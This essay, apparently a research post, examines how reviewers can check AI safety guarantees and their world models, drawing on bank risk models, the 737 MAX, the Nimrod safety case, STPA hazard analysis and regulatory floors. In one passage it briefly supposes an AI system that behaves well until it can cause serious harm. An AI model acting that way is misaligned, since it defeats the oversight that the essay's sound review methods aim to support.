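Boeing wrote the safety assessment, and the FAA reviewed and accepted it. Its assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models, so a reviewer looking for assumptions tailored to one product would not have flagged these. But nobody had checked whether they held for this failure on this aircraft. The FAA and industry had already concluded in a joint 2002 study that methods for including human responses in safety assessments needed improvement.

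The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined how the FAA had approved the 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated a high percentage of approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf, a common practice around the world. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also noted signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

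During development, Boeing also extended MCAS from certain high-speed turns to low speeds, which made a fairly mild system much more aggressive. Pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after the change and kept the same rating, but some documents for the FAA did not reflect the new design. The draft operating manual for pilots no longer included information about MCAS, so the FAA board that assesses training was not fully aware of the system.

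The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account all the warnings that might accompany a failure, and other manufacturers to do the same for their aircraft. It also called for better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show crews which action is most urgent. JATR recommended that the FAA learn of every design assumption early and employ more specialists, including experts in human behaviour. It also recommended that manufacturers have safety staff independent of the designers.

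The accidents do not show that manufacturers' safety assessments are usually wrong. JATR's chairman pointed out that airliners worldwide had averaged only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Manufacturers wrote the safety assessments for most of those aircraft too.

### From loans and aircraft to AI

The bank studies provide evidence about incentives because researchers could compare thousands of estimates that affected a bank's capital with similar ones that did not. No such comparison exists for the 737 MAX, so the case is weaker evidence that Boeing's interests shaped its assumptions. It is better evidence of how analysts can identify the right failure in a hazard analysis but leave out the circumstances that make it dangerous.

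In both industries, regulators knew who had written the models, could demand data, and approved the models anyway. German supervisors had hundreds of models to examine and looked at them one at a time, which made bias hard to see. In the group of loans with the lowest default estimates, the banks' figures implied about 36 defaults among roughly 59,500 loans, but about 315 occurred. For a bank with 100 such loans, that is an average of 0.53 defaults a year instead of the predicted 0.06. If defaults were independent, the bank would still have had none in nearly six years out of ten. A reviewer who sees one developer's world model at a time will have the same difficulty.

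For catastrophic risks, even pooled records may not show that a guarantee is wrong. Suppose a guarantee puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a million per site per year, when the true chance is one in 10,000. If the system runs at 100 sites for 20 years, the expected number of accidents is 0.2, and the probability of seeing none is about 0.82, even though the guarantee is wrong by a factor of 100. The German estimates for the safest companies were wrong by a factor of about nine, and a few years of default data were enough to detect the error.

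Smaller failures could help if they are more frequent and have the same causes as the large ones. Lion Air's previous flight revealed most of what a reviewer needed to know about the faulty assumption, without killing anyone. Brief overloads on a power line might reveal that its real limit is below 100 MW. But some catastrophes may have no smaller version, and an AI system that deliberately behaved well until it could cause serious harm would give no such warnings.

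Almost any reduction in a risk estimate saves a bank some capital. Approval for an AI system is more likely to depend on a single threshold, ε, so a developer has much to gain from an optimistic assumption if its system narrowly fails, but little if it passes comfortably. Developers whose systems narrowly fail most resemble banks that were short of capital, whose estimates were the most biased. If AI developers behave similarly, the bias will be greatest in the systems that only just pass.

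Neither the banks' models nor Boeing's hazard assessment was a formal proof. A proof would have made little difference in the banks' case, because the errors were in the estimates they put into the regulators' formula. Nobody disputed that they had applied the formula correctly.

Formal verification might have helped more with the 737 MAX. If a model had included pilots who responded late or followed the wrong procedure first, a proof that the aircraft would stay under control would probably have failed. Boeing would have learned how heavily safety depended on a quick and correct response. But a modeller could have copied the assumption of an immediate response from the FAA's guidance, and the proof might then have succeeded. Boeing had stated its assumptions explicitly, as GS AI requires, but nobody tested them against the combination of warnings the crews faced.

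## How an outside reviewer can examine the model

In several industries, a firm must already give its regulator a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A GS AI proof would probably reach a reviewer as part of one. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, justifies the practice partly by pointing out that developers know more about their products than regulators do, so they should state and defend their assumptions. But reviewers have accepted some very bad safety cases, and the reasons help show what a better review would need.

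### A safety case that assumed safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod 18 months earlier, after nearly four years' work that cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review*, the official 2009 report, found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

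Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, told the nuclear industry in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the safety case had left 40% of the risks without a proper resolution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case omitted the fact that the bay where fuel could meet hot pipes had no fire suppression. None of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft had helped to write it, and few knew it existed.

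Haddon-Cave also listed common faults in military safety cases, and several could easily recur in a world model. Authors gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They described old aircraft as originally designed and left out the effects of age, much as the battery model leaves out the wear on its cells. Auditors checked that authors had followed the right process but not whether the argument was any good.

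Leveson (2011) examined the safety-case approach as a whole in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's, and puts first among them confirmation bias, the tendency of people who set out to argue that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reject some objections to safety cases as based on false premises, such as the belief that firms write them only at the end of development, but they accept that the objection about confirmation bias is credible. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that research shows it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

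Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The higher rates are weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling would be dangerous under any kind of regulation. The argument about bias is stronger, and it applies to GS AI too, because a proof checker prevents bias in the inference but not in the premises.

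Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would explain how they manage the risks instead of assuming that the system is safe. A reviewer of a GS AI guarantee can take the same attitude by assuming that the proof is valid and looking for ways the system could still cause harm. That search can follow eight steps:

1. Restate the guarantee in the form "if these assumptions hold, then this outcome is excluded".
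2. List the hazards before reading the developer's list.
3. Compare the lists and ask the developer to account for each gap.
4. Mark each simplification as conservative, non-conservative or unknown.
5. Weaken the assumptions one at a time and see where the proof fails.
6. Run mechanical checks on the specification and the proof.
7. Ask for abandoned models and failed proofs.
8. Find out which assumptions the operator can monitor, and what happens when one fails.

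### Restating the guarantee

For the power line, the restatement is that if demand never exceeds 110 MW and exceeds 100 MW for at most six hours a day, and if the battery starts each day with 60 MWh and instantly delivers whatever the controller requests up to 20 MW, then the flow on the line will never exceed 100 MW. This conclusion doesn't cover fire, hot conductors or customers losing power, though a mayor who has read only that the controller is "proved safe" might suppose that it does.

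The restatement should also identify the controller. Ammann points out that outsiders need good reason to trust that a proof is about the system in front of them. A developer might prove a property of version 3 and then install version 3.1. To rule this out, the reviewer can compute digital fingerprints of the verified program and the installed one. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so matching fingerprints show that the files are identical. If the proof is about a separate mathematical description of the program, somebody must still show that the program behaves as described.

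This step exposes claims that go beyond the proof. It doesn't reveal whether the assumptions are true or what they leave out.

### An independent list of hazards

A reviewer who starts with a polished list of 40 hazards is likely to spend the time checking those 40. It's better to make a separate list first, using a method that doesn't depend on inspiration. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains one such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in detail. Older methods mostly cover component failures, while STPA also covers accidents in which every component works as intended but the combination is dangerous.

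One of the handbook's examples involves aircraft batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system that opened valves to clear smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves couldn't move and smoke couldn't escape properly. An engineer who studied the battery and the valves separately could easily have missed this connection.

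STPA has four steps. The analyst begins by listing the losses that people want to avoid, such as deaths, damage to equipment or a town without electricity. The analyst then identifies hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its environment, which is narrower than the word's meaning elsewhere in GS AI discussions. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage, because people find it harder to spot omissions in a long list. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard is meant to specify what "unsafe" means.

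For the power line, a reviewer might write five:

- The supply system heats the conductors beyond what they can withstand.
- It releases fire or toxic gas near people.
- It leaves the hospital or other essential users without power.
- It delivers a voltage that damages equipment.
- It sends current through equipment that somebody is repairing.

The reviewer can invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the system must not leave the hospital without power". This already gives the reviewer five requirements to compare with the developer's single requirement.

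The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. Here the grid operator instructs the controller, the controller commands the battery, and meters report demand and stored energy. A separate timer starts the charging. The analyst then considers four ways each command could be dangerous. The table shows these for the command to discharge the battery.

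| Problem with the command | Example | In the developer's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The demand meter reads low, so the controller does not discharge | No, the meter is exact |
| Given when harmful | The battery discharges while a crew is repairing the connection | No |
| Given at the wrong time | Discharge begins two seconds after demand rises | No, the response is instant |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The battery runs out before the peak ends | Yes, but only for a battery that starts with 60 MWh |

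Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could happen. The meter might have drifted, or a technician might have entered the wrong scale. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for these scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps in them.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They helped develop STPA, so a reviewer should want other evidence too. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) found that an STPA-based analysis could identify more hazards than a method based on failures and vulnerabilities but could take longer, and that every method tested had weaknesses. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that two engineers at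 Google, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

Developers of the most advanced AI systems could use such a method. Mylius found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius tried STPA on a published sketch of an AI safety case and concluded that STPA can find causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also applies STPA to frontier AI. One of its constraints requires safeguards and oversight to always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. This is sensible, but no verifier could check it until somebody decided how to measure safeguards and capabilities on the same scale.

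STPA systematically examines only what is in the diagram. If the reviewer forgets the charging timer, the analysis won't cover what happens when the timer starts too early. The people who run the equipment are the best protection against such omissions, since a line engineer could add the timer in a minute. Haddon-Cave recalled that at an inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were.

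### Accounting for the gaps

The reviewer can now compare the two lists. A hazard may be missing from the developer's list for any of four acceptable reasons. The model may cover it under another name, as the limit on demand covers a heatwave's effect on air conditioning. Another safeguard may deal with it, such as a fire wall that a different authority has approved. The developer may have evidence that the risk is negligible, or may agree that the guarantee doesn't cover it. Each reason except the last needs evidence. If the developer has no explanation, the hazard's likelihood and severity remain in doubt until somebody finds evidence about them, such as accident records from similar sites.

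Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0, a framework for safety arguments, records such doubts as "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. Each defeater appears in the argument next to the claim it challenges. If the developer refutes it, the refutation stays on record too. If nobody can refute it, it remains as a residual doubt, and somebody has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. For the power line, one defeater would be "the conductors may overheat at 100 MW on a hot day". Recording defeaters works against confirmation bias because later readers will see the objections along with the argument, but it only covers objections that somebody has thought of.

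The overlap between the lists gives a rough idea of how many hazards both sides missed. Suppose the reviewer lists 20 specific ways of causing harm, the developer lists 30, and 15 appear on both lists. The developer found 15 of the reviewer's 20, or 75%. If the developer also found 75% of all the hazards, the total is

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40

The combined list contains 35 hazards, so about five are missing from both lists. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the lists are independent and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both sides will find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, so the number missing is probably higher than five.

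The reviewer should begin with the gaps that could kill someone, and should not demand a written answer about every trivial one. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* warns of a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

### Testing the assumptions

Next, the reviewer marks the direction of each simplification, weakens each assumption slightly and runs the proof again. For the power line, the results look like this:

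| Assumption | Direction | When the proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| Demand may follow any pattern within the limits | Conservative | Already as weak as the limits allow |
| Demand never exceeds 110 MW | Unknown without demand records | At any higher limit |
| Demand exceeds 100 MW for at most 6 hours a day | Unknown without demand records | At any longer time |
| The battery starts each day with 60 MWh | Unknown without its age and charging plan | At any lower figure |
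| The battery can deliver 20 MW | Unknown without a test | Below 10 MW |
| The battery responds instantly | Non-conservative | At any delay while demand is rising above 100 MW |
| The demand meter is exact | Non-conservative | If it reads low at all |
| The line can carry 100 MW in all weather | Non-conservative | At any lower limit |

A small error in the meter matters. If the meter reads 1% low when demand is 110 MW, the controller receives a reading of 108.9 MW and discharges 8.9 MW, so the line carries 101.1 MW.

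Lowering the line's limit to 95 MW exposes another gap. The model restricts how long demand can exceed 100 MW but not how long it can exceed 95 MW. On a permitted day, demand could be 110 MW for 6 hours and 100 MW for the other 18. To hold the flow at 95 MW, the battery would have to supply

15 MW × 6 h + 5 MW × 18 h = 180 MWh

which is three times what it holds. Real demand almost certainly drops overnight, but nothing in the model says so. The developer would have to add that assumption, and the reviewer would have to check it.

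A reviewer who weakens one assumption at a time can miss failures that appear only when two are weakened together. Suppose the town buys a 66 MWh battery to provide some margin. The proof then succeeds with demand of up to 111 MW for 6 hours, or 110 MW for 6.6 hours, since each takes 66 MWh from the battery. But 111 MW for 6.6 hours takes 72.6 MWh, and the proof fails. The eight assumptions in the table form 28 pairs, far too many to test when each proof took months of work. A reviewer can now test them all overnight with the same AI tools that let a developer search for a convenient model.

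These tests show which assumptions matter most, but not whether demand will reach 111 MW. Weakening the assumptions also won't add a missing variable for fire to the model.

### Mechanical checks

A reviewer can detect some faults in a specification without knowing anything about batteries. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never produces a request satisfies this, so the proof would succeed without showing whether acknowledgments work.

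Software detects a vacuous result by replacing part of the specification with something impossible and running the verifier again. The example becomes "every request is followed by something impossible". If that also passes, the model contains no requests. The reviewer can do the same for the power line with the specification "whenever demand exceeds 100 MW, the flow stays at or below 100 MW". Replacing the second half with something impossible should make the proof fail, and for the battery model it does. If the developer had used records from a mild spring and limited demand to 95 MW, the altered specification would have passed, because demand in the model would never exceed 100 MW.

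The check can also find the contradiction that appears when the battery model covers a year of slow overnight charging. The reviewer writes "after a day that uses all 60 MWh, the next day's flow stays within the limit", and again replaces the second half with a statement that can't be true. The altered version passes because the model never allows another day to follow one that uses all 60 MWh.

Vacuity is a common problem. According to Gurfinkel and Chechik, IBM researchers reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem. Commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuity, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that there is no equivalent test for the hand-written checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. A reviewer should therefore not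 assume that an AI system that wrote and verified a model also tested it for vacuity.

Some specifications contain parts that add nothing, whatever system they are applied to. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls these specifications inherently vacuous and describes a way to detect them before anyone builds a model. Suppose a developer requires that the flow never exceed 100 MW and also that, at every moment, either the flow is at most 100 MW or an alarm sounds. Any system that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so a system with no alarm could satisfy both, even though the second appears to require one.

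A reviewer can also look for a minimal set of assumptions, meaning one where removing any assumption breaks the proof. The simplest method is to delete the assumptions one at a time and restore any that the proof needs. Suppose the developer also assumes that the air stays below 30 °C, and the proof works without this assumption. This shows only that the specification takes no account of heat, not that the system is safe on hot days.

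A proof can have more than one minimal set of assumptions. Suppose the submission also assumes that a circuit breaker will cut the line off before the flow exceeds 100 MW. That assumption alone is then enough to prove the specification, but so are the demand and battery assumptions together. A tool that deletes the breaker assumption first will return only the demand and battery assumptions. The reviewer should ask for the other sets too, because the breaker would keep the flow within its limit by blacking out the town.

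The reviewer can also build deliberately faulty controllers, which the specification should reject. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) distinguishes this kind of test, a coverage check that alters the system, from a vacuity check, which alters the specification. It cites interviews in which 7 of 30 practitioners said they used deliberate faults to check whether a property was real, and 8 said they inspected examples. Similarly, Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against repeated requests and found that the program still passed.

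| Faulty controller | Does the specification reject it? |
|---|---|
| Never discharges the battery | Yes, the flow reaches 110 MW |
| Discharges at 20 MW throughout the peak | Yes, the battery is empty after 3 hours |
| Disconnects the hospital at every peak, if the model allows it | No |
| Recharges at 20 MW while demand is 95 MW | The model has no charging, so nobody can run the test |

Counting the states that a verifier has examined cannot replace such tests because, as *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* points out, a model checker may visit every state whether or not it affects the result. A check can also be worthless even though every part of it runs. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* describes checks that get the expected answer from the program under test. For example, if the controller reported its own flow readings and the specification compared the flow with those readings,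 a faulty controller could still pass the check.

Mechanical checks find specifications that require too little and models that accidentally leave out whole situations, but they can't find a hazard that neither the model nor the reviewer's faulty controllers represent.

### Abandoned models and failed proofs

The reviewer should ask for every earlier version of the model and specification, with the date, the verifier's result and the reason for each change. These records show how many attempts the developer made. They may also contain counterexamples, which show how the system could go wrong under assumptions the developer once thought worth trying.

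Suppose one draft of the battery model gave the battery's capacity as 54 MWh, with the note "capacity after eight years". The proof failed because the battery ran out after 5 hours and 24 minutes of the worst peak. The next draft used 60 MWh and had no note. A reviewer who compares the drafts knows that the developer had considered ageing, and can ask what happens in the eighth year.

Ammann wants ARIA's tools to make the origin of choices and changes easy to inspect, so a reviewer could find out when the 54 became 60 without reading thousands of files. But no log will include attempts made on a private computer or ideas an engineer rejected in conversation. A short history may mean that such attempts are missing, or that the team got the model right quickly. The law or the contract determines whether a reviewer can compel a developer to hand over the full record.

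### Monitoring the assumptions

Some assumptions can't be settled before approval but are easy to monitor afterwards. For each one, the reviewer should ask what would reveal a failure and how much time would remain before harm.

| What goes wrong | What would reveal it | Time before an overload |
|---|---|---|
| Demand stays at 112 MW from the start of the peak | Demand meter | 5 hours |
| A peak at 110 MW lasts more than 6 hours | Clock | None, since the battery is already empty |
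| The battery has lost capacity | A test discharge in spring | Weeks or months |
| The battery stops responding during the peak | Comparison of requested and delivered power | None |
| Hot weather lowers the line's limit to 95 MW | Temperature sensors on the conductors | Minutes, because conductors take time to heat up |

In the first case, the battery supplies 12 MW, so the operators have 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours to respond before it runs out. In the second case, an alarm triggered only when the model's assumption fails comes too late. A better monitor would compare the remaining energy with the demand forecast. After five hours at 110 MW, the battery has 10 MWh left, enough for one more hour, and the monitor could warn the operators if the forecast showed no drop in demand within that hour.

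The table includes the temperature sensors only because the reviewer listed hazards independently. A monitor designed solely from the developer's model would omit them.

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a safe response. If demand is 112 MW and the battery is empty, somebody has to disconnect 12 MW of customers, and the reviewer should find out whether the hospital is among them. Ammann proposes that developers of some automated systems certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as a single system. A reviewer could then check whether the backup depends on the same assumption that failed. For example, a backup that relies on the battery would not help if the battery had stopped responding.

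### The reviewer's finding

After these steps, a reviewer of the battery controller might issue the following finding:

> The proof is valid and applies to the version of the controller that the developer plans to install. It shows that the flow on the line will not exceed 100 MW as long as demand, the length of the peak and the battery stay within the model's limits. It does not cover hot conductors, voltage, fire, recharging, repair crews or customers who lose power. The limits on demand, peak length and stored energy leave no margin, and the model wrongly assumes that the line can carry 100 MW in all weather, that the battery responds instantly and that the demand meter is exact. An earlier proof failed when the developer allowed for an ageing battery. The proof does not yet justify approval. The developer should repeat it with a line limit that depends on temperature, an aged battery,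 realistic delays and meter errors, and overnight recharging. The grid company should install temperature sensors on the conductors and agree with the town which customers it will disconnect first in an emergency. Fire, voltage and the safety of repair crews need separate assessments.

The finding doesn't accuse the developer of hiding anything, and it would be the same if every omission were an honest mistake.

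### When the developer knows more

In the power-line example, the reviewer knew enough to question how the model treats the weather. A reviewer of an AI system that designs chemical processes may know far less than the developer, and the developer's AI may know more than either. Haddon-Cave, quoting the safety engineer Tim Kelly, said that even in ordinary engineering, people too often lack the skills to challenge a safety case's assumptions.

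A reviewer without subject expertise can still restate the guarantee, provided they can read the specification. If nobody outside the firm can state the guarantee in plain words, that is a good reason to withhold approval. The mechanical checks also require little knowledge of the subject, but they need someone who understands formal methods and can run the tools independently. A reviewer who knew nothing about power lines could find that a proof was vacuous, that it had no margin, or that the developer had changed a number after a failure.

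A reviewer who is new to the field will have the most trouble with the steps that depend on knowing it. They will list few hazards and have to mark most simplifications as unknown. Treating every unknown as non-conservative protects the public but can delay a good system for months. Hiring people who have operated similar equipment would help, but for a new kind of AI system there may be none.

The reviewer could also use AI. Mylius suggests that a systematic method such as STPA would let language models do more of the hazard analysis and reduce the work for human experts. But if the reviewer and the developer use the same model, or two models trained on much the same text, their lists may overlap almost completely because both models miss the same hazards. The number of missing hazards estimated from that overlap would then be close to zero, even if many remained. The reviewer would do better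 to use several different models, give each the description of the system without the developer's analysis, and have people with practical experience add to the results.

ARIA is funding research on tools for this problem. Ammann wants auditing tools that help people find unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and oversight tools that direct their attention to the decisions that most need it. The hope is that a small human team could reliably audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents. These were still aims in May 2026. Even if the tools work well, a tool that selects cases for the reviewer also determines what the reviewer doesn't see, so the developer shouldn't configure it.

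A reviewer who can't follow an explanation can still test its predictions. If the developer's AI produces 50 pages on why the conductors will stay cool, the reviewer can ask it to predict the highest temperature they will reach on each of the next ten hot days. If it predicts 70 °C and the sensors measure 85 °C, the reviewer can tell that something in the explanation is wrong without finding the error. This works for quantities that change every day, but it can't test a claim that a fire will happen less than once in a thousand years. For rare disasters, a reviewer who knows little about the field still has to rely on someone who knows more.

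## Arrangements that limit the developer's choice

All of the reviewer's checks come after the developer has written the model. A regulator or legislature can act earlier, by limiting what the developer may write or by changing what it gains from a convenient assumption. GS AI systems have no track record under such rules, so the evidence comes from banking, economic theory and the first months of European AI regulation.

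### Hazard lists and standard models

A regulator can publish a list of hazards that every world model must represent. For a battery on a power line, the list might include fire, hot conductors, ageing cells, recharging and loss of power to the hospital. A developer could leave out a hazard only by saying so and giving evidence that it doesn't matter. A submission that left out fire without doing so would be incomplete, so the reviewer would not have to guess whether the developer had overlooked the hazard, wanted to save effort or was hiding it.

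The European Union has a list of this kind for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act requires the developers of these models to address "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives five examples: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and threats to people's fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Nearly 1,000 participants helped draw it up, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories must always assess the first four of those risks and look for others that their own model might pose.

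The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The law firm Bristows notes that an informal grace period for signatories ended on the same date, after which the Commission can impose fines. For models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement begins in August 2027. Four months of enforcement are too few to show whether the list has changed what developers examine. An AI controller for a town's electricity would probably come under a different part of the Act, on high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed those rules to December 2027.

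Entries as broad as "loss of control" leave the developer a lot of choice. A battery maker could satisfy an entry that says only "fire" by adding to its model a fire that happens once in a billion years. To prevent this, the regulator has to set requirements for how the model treats each hazard, for instance that the line's limit may fall to 90 MW on hot days. Doing this for every entry amounts to writing a standard model.

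A standard model stops developers from picking convenient assumptions, but any mistake in it affects everyone who uses it. Suppose 200 towns install battery controllers. If each developer writes its own model, and each model has an independent 5% chance of missing a serious hazard, about ten towns will be exposed. If all 200 use one standard model with the same 5% chance of error, the average is still ten, but there is a 95% chance that no town is exposed and a 5% chance that all of them are. This is worse if towns rely on their neighbours in an emergency. But a model that 200 towns depend on should attract more scrutiny than any single developer's model, and one accident would be enough to correct it everywhere. If the extra scrutiny cut the chance of error from 5% to 1%, the average number of exposed towns would fall to two. Boeing's assumptions about pilots were close to a standard model,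 because it used them for all its aircraft.

Regulators also know less than developers about new products. A hazard list written for today's batteries could miss the characteristic failure of a new chemistry, and the only people who have seen that failure may work for the manufacturer. Developers may treat the list as complete and stop looking for other hazards. The duty to search for further risks is meant to prevent that, but when a developer doesn't mention a hazard outside the list, the reviewer still has to guess whether the developer ruled it out or never considered it.

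The AI Office has tried to improve its knowledge by appointing Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and ARIA's *Funded projects* includes his work on the formal certification of AI agents. He can assess a world model critically, but he has also helped develop one of the methods the office may have to judge, which is hard to avoid in a small field.

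### A floor under the developer's figure

Bank regulators have found a compromise between a bank's own model and a standard one. The bank may use its own, but a floor limits how much capital this can save. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, explain the calculation. A bank adds up its assets after weighting each for risk, so that a risky loan counts for more than a safe one, and its capital must be at least a certain percentage of the total. Under the final version of Basel III, the total that counts is

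max(total from the bank's own models, 0.725 × total from the standard method)

In the Basel Committee's example, the bank's approved methods give a total of 76 and the standard method gives 140. The floor is 0.725 × 140 = 101.5, so the bank must use 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, the bank must hold 8.12 instead of 6.08. Under the standard method alone, it would have to hold 11.2.

The floor limits the size of the bias but does not remove the incentive to underestimate. If an honest estimate for this bank were 120, lowering it to 101.5 would still save capital, but lowering it further would save nothing more. The floor also applies to the bank's total, not to each group of loans. Suppose two groups each have a standard total of 100, and the bank's models give 40 for one and 105 for the other. The sum is 145, exactly 72.5% of 200, so the floor has no effect even if 40 is a gross understatement.

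Regulators adopted the floor because banks' models disagreed too much. In a 2013 study, the Basel Committee had 32 large banking groups assess the same hypothetical loans. The differences would have moved a 10% capital ratio by less than one percentage point for 22 of the groups, but by as much as two points for the outliers. The European Central Bank later spent five years reviewing banks' models. The review produced over 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or about 12% for the models it covered.

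People draw opposite conclusions from the review. According to Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, a senior French supervisor argues that such repairs have already dealt with the variation between banks. Arnal and Lannoo wrote in June 2026 that material differences had remained after the review, though their figures come from before it ended. Banks were already using the models when the review found these faults, so ordinary supervision had let many of them through, which supports having a limit that works even when nobody has found the error.

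The floor is part of an international agreement, but not all members have fully adopted it. It was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions by September 2025, though some applied it below its full level (Basel Committee, 2025). In the EU, the floor is 55% for 2026 and will not reach 72.5% until 2030. At 55%, the bank in the example has a floor of 77, just above the 76 from its own methods. The United Kingdom will introduce the floor in January 2027 and, according to KPMG, phase it in until January 2030. Canada's regulator has paused its remaining increases indefinitely, Investment Executive reports.

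By contrast, the US proposal of March 2026 has no general floor, but it would abolish most internal models for credit and operational risk, which leaves much less for a floor to limit. Arnal and Lannoo are more worried about trading risks, where banks would keep their models. In some cases a bank could use the standard figure when it is lower than the model's, so the standard would act as a ceiling. Schroeder reported in *Bowman* (2026) that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expects a final vote by the end of December 2026.

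Firms that lose money because of a floor have a lasting reason to lobby against it. The full output floor would raise EU banks' risk charges by 8% on average by 2033, according to *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025), and the industry wants the EU to soften it. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting the push for relief. The European Commission promised in July 2026 to make proposals on the floor, and Roux (2026) expects legislative proposals early in 2027 (*EU Commission cautiously frames sensitive debate on banking reforms*).

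A floor would not transfer directly to a GS AI guarantee, because approval is usually a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a regulator accepts a yearly accident risk of at most 1 in 10,000, and its standard model estimates the risk of a typical controller at 1 in 1,000. With a floor of 72.5% of that estimate, no controller could be credited with a risk below 7.25 in 10,000, so even an excellent one would fail. If the standard model's estimate were 1 in 10,000, the floor would be below the threshold, and a developer with an optimistic model would pass with or without the floor.

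A floor makes more sense for a quantity, such as the size of the battery. Suppose the regulator's standard worst case is demand of 115 MW for 8 hours. Holding the line at 100 MW would take 15 × 8 = 120 MWh, and the floor would be 0.725 × 120 = 87 MWh. The developer would have to install 87 MWh, even though its model requires only 60. The extra energy would cover an ageing battery or a slow response, even if the model included neither. On the worst hot day, with the line's limit at 95 MW, the battery would run out after 5 hours and 48 minutes, 12 minutes too soon. A floor protects against an omitted hazard only if the extra capacity can offset it. Extra capacity does not help against fire, and a larger battery gives a fire more to burn.

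### Rivals who look for omissions

Competitors have a reason to find what a developer left out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its analysis, the parties can withhold facts but can't fake them. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker knows which facts matter and what each party wants, because even a single party will disclose the relevant facts if the decision maker assumes the worst about anything withheld. If the decision maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough.

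Evidence from interested parties can be enough when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Suppose a reviewer is about to approve a battery that is likely to catch fire. A rival manufacturer that knows this can show the test results and win the contract. If the reviewer is about to refuse a safe battery, its developer can show evidence that it is safe. Whichever mistake the reviewer is about to make, somebody wants to correct it and can prove the relevant fact, so the reviewer doesn't have to know in advance that fire is an issue.

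The argument fails if nobody has both the motive and the knowledge to expose a hazard. If two manufacturers buy their cells from the same factory, revealing a fire hazard in the cells would ruin both bids, so neither will mention it. The people who live beside the battery would want the reviewer to know, but they have no test results. A firm that builds power lines might have the motive, since the town could buy a second line instead of a battery, but the firm would need access to the cells to test them.

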